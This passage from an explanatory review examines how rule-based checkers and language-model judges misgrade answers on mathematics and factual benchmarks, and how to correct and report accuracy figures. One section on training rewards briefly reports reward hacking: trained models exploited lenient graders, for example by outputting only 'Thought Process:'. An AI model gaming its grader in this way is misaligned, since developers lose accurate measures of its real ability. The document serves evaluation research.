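In nearly all the disagreements, the judge accepted a response that the checker rejected. The small judge did this 59 times and never did the reverse. Most of these 59 responses were formulas or numbers. They made up 22% of the responses whose reference answer was a formula and 11% of those whose reference answer was a number. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers, GPT-5.5 and the checker almost always agreed.

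These counts don't show which grader was right. Wang and colleagues report that their checker accepted no wrong answers among the 400 responses, and they put the true rate of false acceptances below 0.75% with 95% confidence. But they infer this from the fact that the judge rejected none of the responses the checker accepted, so they would miss any wrong answer that both accepted.

For GPT-5.5, one of the researchers settled a sample of 40 disputes by hand. The researcher saw the end of each response, the reference answer and a grading note, but neither verdict. Six of the responses stopped before giving an answer, which left 34 to judge.

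| Why the checker rejected the response | Disputes | Settled by hand | Checker or reference at fault | Judge at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It couldn't parse an answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| It found no answer in a box | 35 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| It found the answers unequal | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The judge was nearly always right to accept answers that the checker failed to parse, for example when the same value appeared in two algebraic forms or the reference had a multiple-choice letter attached. But it nearly always erred when it accepted a response with no boxed answer. In all eight of those errors, the response broke off mid-reasoning and the judge gave credit for the reasoning.

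With each reason weighted by how common it was, the checker or the reference was wrong in about 87 of the 127 disputes (68%), and the judge was wrong in about 40 (32%). If every answer the checker accepted was correct, the sample contained about 255 correct answers, and the checker rejected a third of them. GPT-5.5 accepted about 5% of the wrong answers. Both estimates rest on only 34 cases and leave out mistakes that the two graders shared.

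A third is far more than the 5% to 14% that rule-based checkers reject in ordinary tests, probably because of how Wang and colleagues chose their problems. They kept NuminaMath problems on which the rule-based checker had marked all eight of a Qwen model's attempts wrong, so problems that the checker can't grade are overrepresented. One problem asks for a maximum and the points where it occurs. Qwen3 8B put the correct maximum, 3√2/4, in one box and the correct points in another. The checker reads only the last box, and it rejected all eight attempts.

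Wang and colleagues nevertheless kept the rule-based checker. Their experiments compare prompts that give a model different amounts of help, and some lead to long, unfinished solutions. A judge that credits unfinished work would make those prompts look more useful than they are. The checker also gives the same verdict each time, and a reader can inspect its rules.

### Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini

The choice between two language models as graders can matter as much as the choice between a model and a set of rules. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared two graders on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. One was Omni-Judge, a verifier that Omni-MATH's creators trained to grade it. The other was GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with a grading prompt adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, another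 difficult test.

A mathematician first read all the problems twice and corrected 647 of them. Ballon and colleagues set aside another 247 that could not be graded by comparing final answers, because they asked for a proof or an estimate, came with an image, or were defective in some other way. They then had five models answer the remaining 4,181.

| Model | Accuracy, Omni-Judge | Accuracy, GPT-5 mini | Difference |
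|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | 6.5 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | 4.4 |

When Omni-Judge grades the answers, Kimi K2 Thinking ranks first and Gemini 3 Pro ties with GPT-5. Gemini leads by three points when GPT-5 mini is the judge instead. GPT-5 mini doesn't appear to favour GPT-5, which is also made by OpenAI, since switching judges raised GPT-5's score much less than Gemini's, DeepSeek's or Claude's.

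The judges differed more on hard problems. Omni-Judge put Gemini's accuracy 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the collection and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter. The gaps for DeepSeek and Claude also grew steadily with difficulty. Omni-Judge graded GPT-5 and Kimi more strictly than GPT-5 mini did on easy problems but more leniently on the hardest ones, by 2.3 points for GPT-5 and 3.9 for Kimi. The two judges' totals for these models are therefore similar partly because the differences cancel out.

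Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers but gave it nearly the same accuracy, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. The accuracy figures imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of these 338 disputes. In 14, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. In the rest, they found Omni-Judge wrong 81 times and GPT-5 mini wrong 3 times, so Omni-Judge made 96.4% of the errors.

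This percentage, which the abstract gives prominently, is a share of the disputes, not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The judges agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers. If the 100 cases are typical, Omni-Judge was wrong in about 274 disputes, or 6.5% of the 4,181 answers, and GPT-5 mini was wrong in about 10, or 0.2%. Neither figure includes errors that both judges made. Ballon and colleagues don't claim that GPT-5 mini is always right.

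Their conclusion that Omni-Judge can't distinguish between models' abilities on this test is too strong, since both judges place Claude last and DeepSeek fourth. But a judge that is wrong on 6.5% of answers can easily reverse the order of models a few points apart, especially if it makes different mistakes on different models.

### When the comparison needs a proof

Most of Omni-Judge's errors in the sample were failures to assess equivalence, and some of them were elementary. In one problem, the reference answer for the height of a conical flask was 1/2 + √93/6, and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6 inches, which is the same height written over a common denominator. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer, although computer algebra can immediately confirm that two such expressions are equal.

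Another dispute shows how hard a comparison can be. A problem from China's team selection test asks for the smallest possible value of a sum that depends on the order of the numbers 1 to *n*. The reference is itself an unevaluated sum,

min(*n*, 1) + min(*n* − 1, 3) + min(*n* − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2*n* − 1),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. GPT-5 answered ⌈*n*(*n* + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For *n* = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7.

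To show that they always agree, one has to evaluate the sum. The odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on increase while *n*, *n* − 1, *n* − 2 and so on decrease. The smaller number is therefore the odd one at first and the decreasing one later. If *k* is the first position where the decreasing number is no larger than the odd one, the earlier terms add up to (*k* − 1)², and the remaining terms count down from *n* − *k* + 1 to 1. The sum is then

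(*k* − 1)² + (*n* − *k* + 1)(*n* − *k* + 2)/2.

The value of *k* is (*n* + 2)/3, rounded up, so there are three cases:

- If *n* = 3*m*, then *k* = *m* + 1 and the sum is 3*m*² + *m*, which is exactly *n*(*n* + 1)/3.
- If *n* = 3*m* + 1, then *k* = *m* + 1 and the sum is 3*m*² + 3*m* + 1, which is *n*(*n* + 1)/3 plus one third.
- If *n* = 3*m* + 2, then *k* = *m* + 2 and the sum is (*m* + 1)(3*m* + 2), which is again exactly *n*(*n* + 1)/3.

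Rounding up supplies the missing third in the second case, so GPT-5's answer is right.

Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because only one of the two expressions contains a rounding function. GPT-5 mini accepted it, partly because it found the reference's sum in GPT-5's working and could follow the simplification from there. Ballon and colleagues had two mathematicians confirm the result with help from several language models. Comparing the expressions numerically for *n* from 1 to 100 would give strong evidence that they are equivalent, but not proof.

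Grading against a reference is useful because comparing two answers is normally much easier than solving the problem. This advantage shrinks when the reference is an unevaluated sum or a condition, because the judge then needs to be good at mathematics. Ballon and colleagues warn that judges may not remain more capable than the models they grade.

### Faulty references and unsuitable problems

Of the 14 faulty cases among the 100 disputes, 11 had a wrong or incomplete reference and 3 had an ambiguous problem statement. One problem was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) but leaves out (9, 2), which also works because *mn* − 1 is 17 and *m*² + *n*² is 85, five times 17.

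In fact there are infinitely many such pairs. GPT-5 answered that they are all the positive solutions of *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1), and explained how to generate them. As instructed, GPT-5 mini treated the reference as correct, and it rejected the answer. Omni-Judge accepted the answer only because GPT-5's solutions include the four listed pairs, and didn't detect that the reference was incomplete.

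GPT-5 mini gave the wrong verdict in 9 of the 14 faulty cases and Omni-Judge in 5. Among judges of factual answers, too, the models that followed references most closely also repeated the references' mistakes most often. If 14% of all 338 disputes involve a faulty problem or reference, about 47 problems are affected, or 1.1% of the cleaned collection. The true share is probably higher, because some faulty references lead both judges to the same wrong verdict and so cause no dispute.

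Wang and colleagues found ten defective references among their 354 problems. One gives 4884 as the largest palindrome of a certain kind when the correct answer is 49894. Others are garbled or cut off, such as one that reads "≤ −2" with no variable. Such faults are easy to overlook. Two of the researchers had independently concluded that 18 of the problems showed a genuine failure of reasoning by the model. When they later reread the raw responses to these 18, they found that five had defective references.

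A language model wasn't much help in finding such problems. Wang and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5.5 review problems that models had failed and flag those with grading or formatting errors. On the 74 problems that both reviewed, the agent and the researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether there was such an error, with a Cohen's κ of only 0.14. The agent flagged 6 of the 20 problems where the researchers blamed the grader.

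Ballon and colleagues had set aside 247 problems that don't suit grading by comparison, and judges wrongly rejected answers to some of them. On 28 problems with missing images, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem asks for an estimate and awards up to 20 points depending on how close it is. GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 would earn 18.44 points, but Omni-Judge rejected it because it differs from the exact number, 130,348. On a problem that asks the solver to prove or disprove a claim, GPT-5 wrote "True" and gave a proof, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because the claim is listed as "proven" in the reference.

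### How developers build and test trained verifiers

A trained verifier is a general language model fine-tuned on graded examples. Each example has a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer, and a label for whether the candidate is right. The method is much like BEM's, but the starting model is larger and can handle mathematical notation.

The examples need to cover many kinds of answer and many kinds of mistake. *AutoVerifier* (2026) combines two existing collections of graded examples with question-and-answer pairs from general sources such as WebInstruct, and adds examples made to test particular errors. It uses them to build a grader from program code and a language model, and compares this grader with two trained verifiers, xVerify and CompassVerifier. One of its four benchmarks, VerifierBench, comes from the same paper as CompassVerifier, so CompassVerifier may have an advantage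 on it, as with BEM and the SQuAD pairs.

Two unrelated benchmarks called VerifyBench appeared in 2025, so a score "on VerifyBench" can refer to either. The one from May, *VerifyBench* (2025), pairs each question with one right and one wrong response, so a grader that accepts everything scores 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 92.9% and Qwen3 32B scored 95.8%. Small models scored much lower, with 81.1% for Qwen3 1.7B and 61.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Because right and wrong responses are equally common, a score of 95.8% means that the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates average 4.2%, though one may be much higher than the other.

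The May benchmark also has a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, on which the best accuracy was 72.4%. The researchers chose its examples because language-model judges had disagreed about them. Math-Verify graded the numbers and expressions in this set more accurately than any of the language models did, but it might not do so on ordinary answers. Choosing cases that confuse language models puts them at a disadvantage, just as Wang and colleagues' problems put the rule-based checker at a disadvantage.

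The July 2025 *VerifyBench* uses answers from a single model, QwQ-32B, and people labelled those answers in several rounds. It compares verifiers that see only the boxed answer against verifiers that see the full response, and short replies against long reasoning. A verifier that sees only the box can't find an answer written elsewhere. Showing it the full response fixes this, but it may then, as GPT-5.5 did, give credit for reasoning that never reaches an answer. The paper also cites evidence that trained verifiers can be too lenient.

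### Rules first, then a model

In a cascade, a rule-based checker grades every answer, and a language model regrades only those that the checker rejects. Xin's audit used "cascade" for a series of rules, but here the last stage is a model. Xu and colleagues developed TinyV for this last stage.

Suppose the rules reject a share *a* of right answers and accept a share *b* of wrong ones. Among the answers that reach it, the model rejects a share *p* of the right ones and accepts a share *q* of the wrong ones. For the cascade as a whole,

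false-rejection rate = *a* × *p*,

false-acceptance rate = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*.

The first rate can't be higher than the rules' own because *p* is at most 1, and the second can't be lower because *q* can't be negative. A cascade can therefore accept right answers that the rules rejected, but it can't correct a false acceptance. For example, if the rules accept 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000, the cascade never passes that answer to the model.

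In the earlier invented test, when the second grader reviews the checker's rejections, it accepts 100 of the 120 right answers among them but also 25 wrong ones. The table compares this with the result for a weaker model that gets only 200 of 1,000 answers right, assuming the same grading error rates.

| Model under test | Mistakes by rules alone | Mistakes by the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 right | 120 false rejections | 20 false rejections, 25 false acceptances |
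| 200 of 1,000 right | 30 false rejections | 5 false rejections, 100 false acceptances |

The cascade makes fewer mistakes than the rules on the strong model's answers, but more than three times as many on the weak model's. It reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than half of the rejections it overturns were mistaken. When the model is weak, few of the rejected answers are correct, so the cascade has few mistaken rejections to fix and many wrong answers it could accept.

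Rejected responses often include many correct ones. Xu and colleagues found that 87,000 of 226,000 rejected responses (38.5%) were right. The other 139,000 were wrong, so the value of rechecking depends heavily on how many wrong answers the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepted 5% of them would let in about 7,000. At 40%, the lowest rate consistent with Cai and colleagues' counts for their language model, it would let in about 56,000.

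A cascade that passed the rule-based checker's rejections to the language model would have graded Cai and colleagues' 500 answers less accurately than the checker alone. The checker accepted no wrong answers, so its rejections included all 168 wrong answers that the language model accepted. The cascade would have accepted those 168 and recovered at most 52 right answers.

Cai and colleagues also used a cascade to compute rewards during training. Their rule-based checker graded each response, and TinyV reviewed a random tenth of those it rejected. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training with each kind of reward.

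| Trained model | Rules only | Language model only | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% |

The cascade did better than the language model alone for all four models, but better than the rules alone for only one. The test may somewhat favour the rules, because the researchers prompted the models to write final answers that a rule-based checker could read, and training with rule-based rewards also teaches models to write such answers.

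TinyV's false acceptances are another likely reason. For the smaller Qwen model, TinyV reviewed rejected answers amounting to 8.1% of all responses and overturned 22.9% of them. If it reviewed a tenth of the rejections, the checker had rejected 81% of all responses and accepted 19%. At the same rate, reviewing every rejection would have raised the accepted share by about 18.5 percentage points. If TinyV were always right, the checker would have missed about half of the right answers. Cai and colleagues' checker is simpler than Math-Verify, but half is so high that TinyV probably accepted many wrong answers.

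A better model makes the cascade more useful. In Wang and colleagues' sample, an estimated 68% of the rejections that GPT-5.5 would have overturned were mistaken, so a cascade would have reduced the total number of errors. It would have saved little work, though, because the checker rejected 829 of the 997 responses and GPT-5.5 would have had to read all 829.

Their results also suggest a more selective cascade, in which GPT-5.5 reviews a rejection only if the checker failed to parse the answer. This would correct about 72 mistakes and add only 3 or 4 false acceptances, whereas letting GPT-5.5 overturn any rejection would correct about 87 mistakes and add about 40 false acceptances. Responses without a final answer would stay rejected under the selective cascade.

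*AutoVerifier* builds a similar distinction into the grader. Its code modules can each give a verdict or abstain, and a language model decides only when all of them abstain. The paper measures how many answers the code decides and how accurate the language model is on the rest, so readers can see which part needs improvement.

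## How do grading errors distort accuracy figures, and can they be corrected?

A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones will give a system whose true accuracy is 90% a score of 81.2%. Anyone who knows the two acceptance rates can calculate the true accuracy from that score. But researchers usually have to estimate the rates from a sample of answers that people have labelled, and the correction can increase the error if the sample is small or comes from a different system.

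### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Let *T* be a system's true accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that the grader accepts, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. The measured accuracy *M* counts accepted answers of both kinds:

*M* = *T* × *r* + (1 − *T*) × *w*.

For the grader above, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.812.

A perfect system would score only 90% with this grader, because *M* equals *r* when *T* is 1. The maximum score can be much lower. Math-Verify's recall on WebInstruct-Verified is 47%, so a system that answered every question correctly would score about 47%. A system can raise its maximum score by writing answers in a form that the grader recognises, as few-shot InstructGPT did on NQ-Open.

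The same grader can overstate one system's accuracy and understate another's. The two kinds of error cancel when a system's true accuracy *T* equals *w* / (1 − *r* + *w*), where *r* is the share of right answers the grader accepts and *w* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The grader overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%. A system with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87%.

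### Gaps and rankings

The formula can also be written as *M* = *w* + (*r* − *w*)*T*. If *r* and *w* are the same for two systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by *r* − *w*. Statisticians call this multiplier Youden's J. A true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.8 with the first grader and to 6 with the more lenient judge. The two systems stay in the same order as long as *r* is larger than *w*, but a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

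Rates that differ between systems can reverse the order. In this invented example, the grader reads System B's answers more reliably than System A's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Right answers accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2% | 2% |
| Measured accuracy | 76.7% | 81.05% |

System A is 5 points more accurate than System B but scores more than 4 points lower. Even if the grader accepted only 90% of B's right answers, the two systems would have nearly equal scores. On NQ-Open, much larger differences of this kind reordered the exact-match ranking.

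### Working back to the true accuracy

Solving the formula for *T* gives

*T* = (*M* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

For the first grader, this is (0.812 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.9. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who warned in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed using the estimator for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

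To see how large that uncertainty is, suppose a system answers 1,500 questions. People label a random 500 of its answers and find 450 right and 50 wrong. The grader accepts 405 of the 450 and 1 of the 50, which gives the same rates of 90% and 2%. It also accepts 812 of the remaining 1,000 answers, which nobody has labelled. The corrected accuracy is again 90%, and its variance is approximately

[*M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + *T*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*k*₁ + (1 − *T*)²*w*(1 − *w*)/*k*₀] / (*r* − *w*)²,

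where *n* is the 1,000 unlabelled answers, *k*₁ the 450 labelled right ones and *k*₀ the 50 labelled wrong ones. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%.

The human labels alone give a narrower interval than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. People judged 450 of 500 answers right, which gives an accuracy of 90% with a margin of 2.6 points. The margin of the Rogan–Gladen estimate would fall only to 2.9 points even if the grader checked an unlimited number of further answers. So when the labels come from a random sample of the same system's answers, this correction can be less precise than using the labels and ignoring the grader.

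Prediction-powered inference makes better use of such labels by treating the grader's verdicts as predictions of the human ones. In its simplest form, a researcher measures the difference between the grader's score and the human figure on the labelled answers, here 8.8 points, and adds it to the grader's score on the unlabelled ones. A weighted version, PPI++, starts from the human figure and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's scores on the unlabelled and labelled answers. This partly corrects for a labelled sample that is unusually easy or hard. The best fraction in this example is about 0.35.

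| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score, uncorrected | 81.2% | ±2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 90.0% | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, simple | 90.0% | ±3.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 90.0% | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 90.0% | ±2.2 points |

The uncorrected score has a narrow margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the simple prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. They also proved that the weighted prediction-powered estimate reaches the theoretical minimum variance for right-or-wrong verdicts.

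Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared their correction method with human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a smaller variance than the estimate from human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. Judges probably predict preferences less reliably than they compare answers with a reference. On AlpacaEval, another test of preferences, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to reduce the variance.

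### Error rates from another system

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled answers come from outside the test. Suppose a second system has a true accuracy of 50%, and the grader accepts its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Its measured accuracy is then 46%. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 50%, but adding 8.8 points, the difference found on the first system, gives 54.8%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend Rogan–Gladen when accuracy on the labelled sample differs from accuracy on the test.

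This only works if the error rates carry over, and with exact match and Math-Verify they differed from system to system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the effect of such differences on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key gives the true accuracy. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning but neither its final answer nor a reference, so it was much less accurate than a reference-based grader should be.

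| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Right answers accepted | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.2% | 60.5% | |
| Judge's score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 |

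(The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the leads don't always equal the differences exactly.)

Applying Qwen's error rates to both models made the reversed gap much larger. With shared rates, the correction divides the measured gap by *r* − *w*, about 0.38 here, and dividing by a positive number can't change which model is ahead. A researcher who suspects that grading errors have reversed a ranking therefore needs labelled answers from both models.

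Using separate rates didn't make the Rogan–Gladen estimate reliable either. The judge accepted Gemma's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones, so *r* − *w* was only about 0.09, and the interval for Gemma's lead ran from −64 to +53 points. The weighted prediction-powered estimate ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap, and its interval excluded the true value.

Correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can mislead even when their error rates look similar. On the mathematics questions, the difference between the models' values of *r* − *w* could have been due to chance, and their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart. Rogan–Gladen with shared rates still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded a tie.

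Other researchers have had to assume that error rates measured on one kind of pair also apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether the comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar. None of the labelled pairs had two human-written comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the rates apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

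### Too few labels

Correcting a rate with a small labelled sample can produce an impossible result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For the film collection MovieLens, only three of the labelled items were missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The formula gives a value outside the range from 0% to 100% whenever the measured accuracy is below *w* or above *r*. If a system scores 93% with a grader that supposedly accepts 90% of right answers, the corrected accuracy is 103%. Such a result means that chance has affected the figures or that the grader's error rates on this system's answers differ from those used in the formula.

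A corrected estimate can look plausible and still be unreliable. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test among pregnant women, 5.3% of whom tested positive. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate came from a separate group of 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been negative.

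Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate that, with a language-model judge, about 200 labels are needed for an interval less than 10 points wide, but this is for a favourable case. Their judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and gives the system a score of 30%, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below it. If the score is 70% instead, their variance formula implies that about 540 labels are needed, split equally between right and wrong answers, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

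More labels reduce the effect of chance but don't make a sample representative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled responses for each of the two conditions compared, and the interval for the corrected difference included zero. The paper notes that a larger sample would narrow the interval, but its error rates might still not apply to the responses of interest.

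### Faulty references

If the labellers only compared each answer with the stored reference, the corrected accuracy measures only agreement with those references. Suppose 3% of the references are false, roughly the share of faulty questions that SimpleQA's developers estimated. A system that answered every question correctly would contradict all the false references, so its corrected accuracy would be 97%.

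Labellers who check the facts themselves can identify correct answers that were rejected because the reference answer is false, and count these rejections as grading errors. But such errors are concentrated on a few questions, so a sample of 500 answers would contain only about 15 of them. They also make the grader's error rates differ more between systems, because a system that repeats a common misconception may match a false reference answer.

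### When the verdict is a reward

When developers use the verdicts to train a model, random errors weaken the reward signal by the same factor, *r* − *w*. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found that such errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed.

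Grading errors do more harm when a model can learn which wrong answers the grader accepts. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct grader. In another study, the judge tended to accept responses opening with a standard phrase about reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". False rejections can also change a model's behaviour. One model learned to answer in Chinese because the grader rejected answers in English.

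Cai and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to individual rewards. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, an accepted answer earns 1.11 instead of 1 and a rejected one earns −0.02 instead of 0. The correction assumes that grading errors don't depend on what a response says, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of the correction against errors that a model can exploit. The evidence they reviewed is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from a single training run, and the studies differ too much to compare their effect sizes.

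### What to report about the grader

Readers can allow for grading errors only if a report describes the grader and how it performed on the system's own answers. A description for the invented test with 1,500 answers could look like this.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Math-Verify 0.9.0 |
| Extraction settings | LaTeX and plain expressions, for responses and references |
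| Uncorrected score | 812 of 1,000 answers accepted |
| Right answers accepted | 405 of 450, from a random sample of this system's answers |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1 of 50, from the same sample |
| Answers without a verdict | 7 of 1,000, counted as rejected |
| Estimated accuracy | 90.0% ± 2.2 points, weighted prediction-powered estimate |

For a language-model judge, the full prompt is the equivalent of the settings. Counts are more informative than percentages for the two acceptance rates because they show how uncertain each rate is. One acceptance among 50 wrong answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. This uncertainty matters little for a system that is right 90% of the time, since only a tenth of its answers are wrong, but it could distort a weak system's score considerably.

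A grader that sometimes fails to return a verdict can look strict if the number of missing verdicts isn't reported. Xin points out that a grader that crashes on every wrong answer of a certain kind would appear to have a false-acceptance rate of 0%. She therefore calculates error rates only from completed verdicts, reports the share of answers that received one, and leaves a rate blank if no verdicts were completed.

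Comparing systems requires both acceptance rates for each system. Fiedler also recommends stating whether the scores are corrected, which labelled answers the correction used, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. When two systems answer the same questions, the calculation should keep their answers to each question together. It should also keep together one system's repeated answers to the same question, since a checker's errors cluster by problem.

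Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, since those outputs change as the model learns. They also ask researchers to name the grader used for the final evaluation separately from the one that supplied the rewards, and to publish the individual verdicts.
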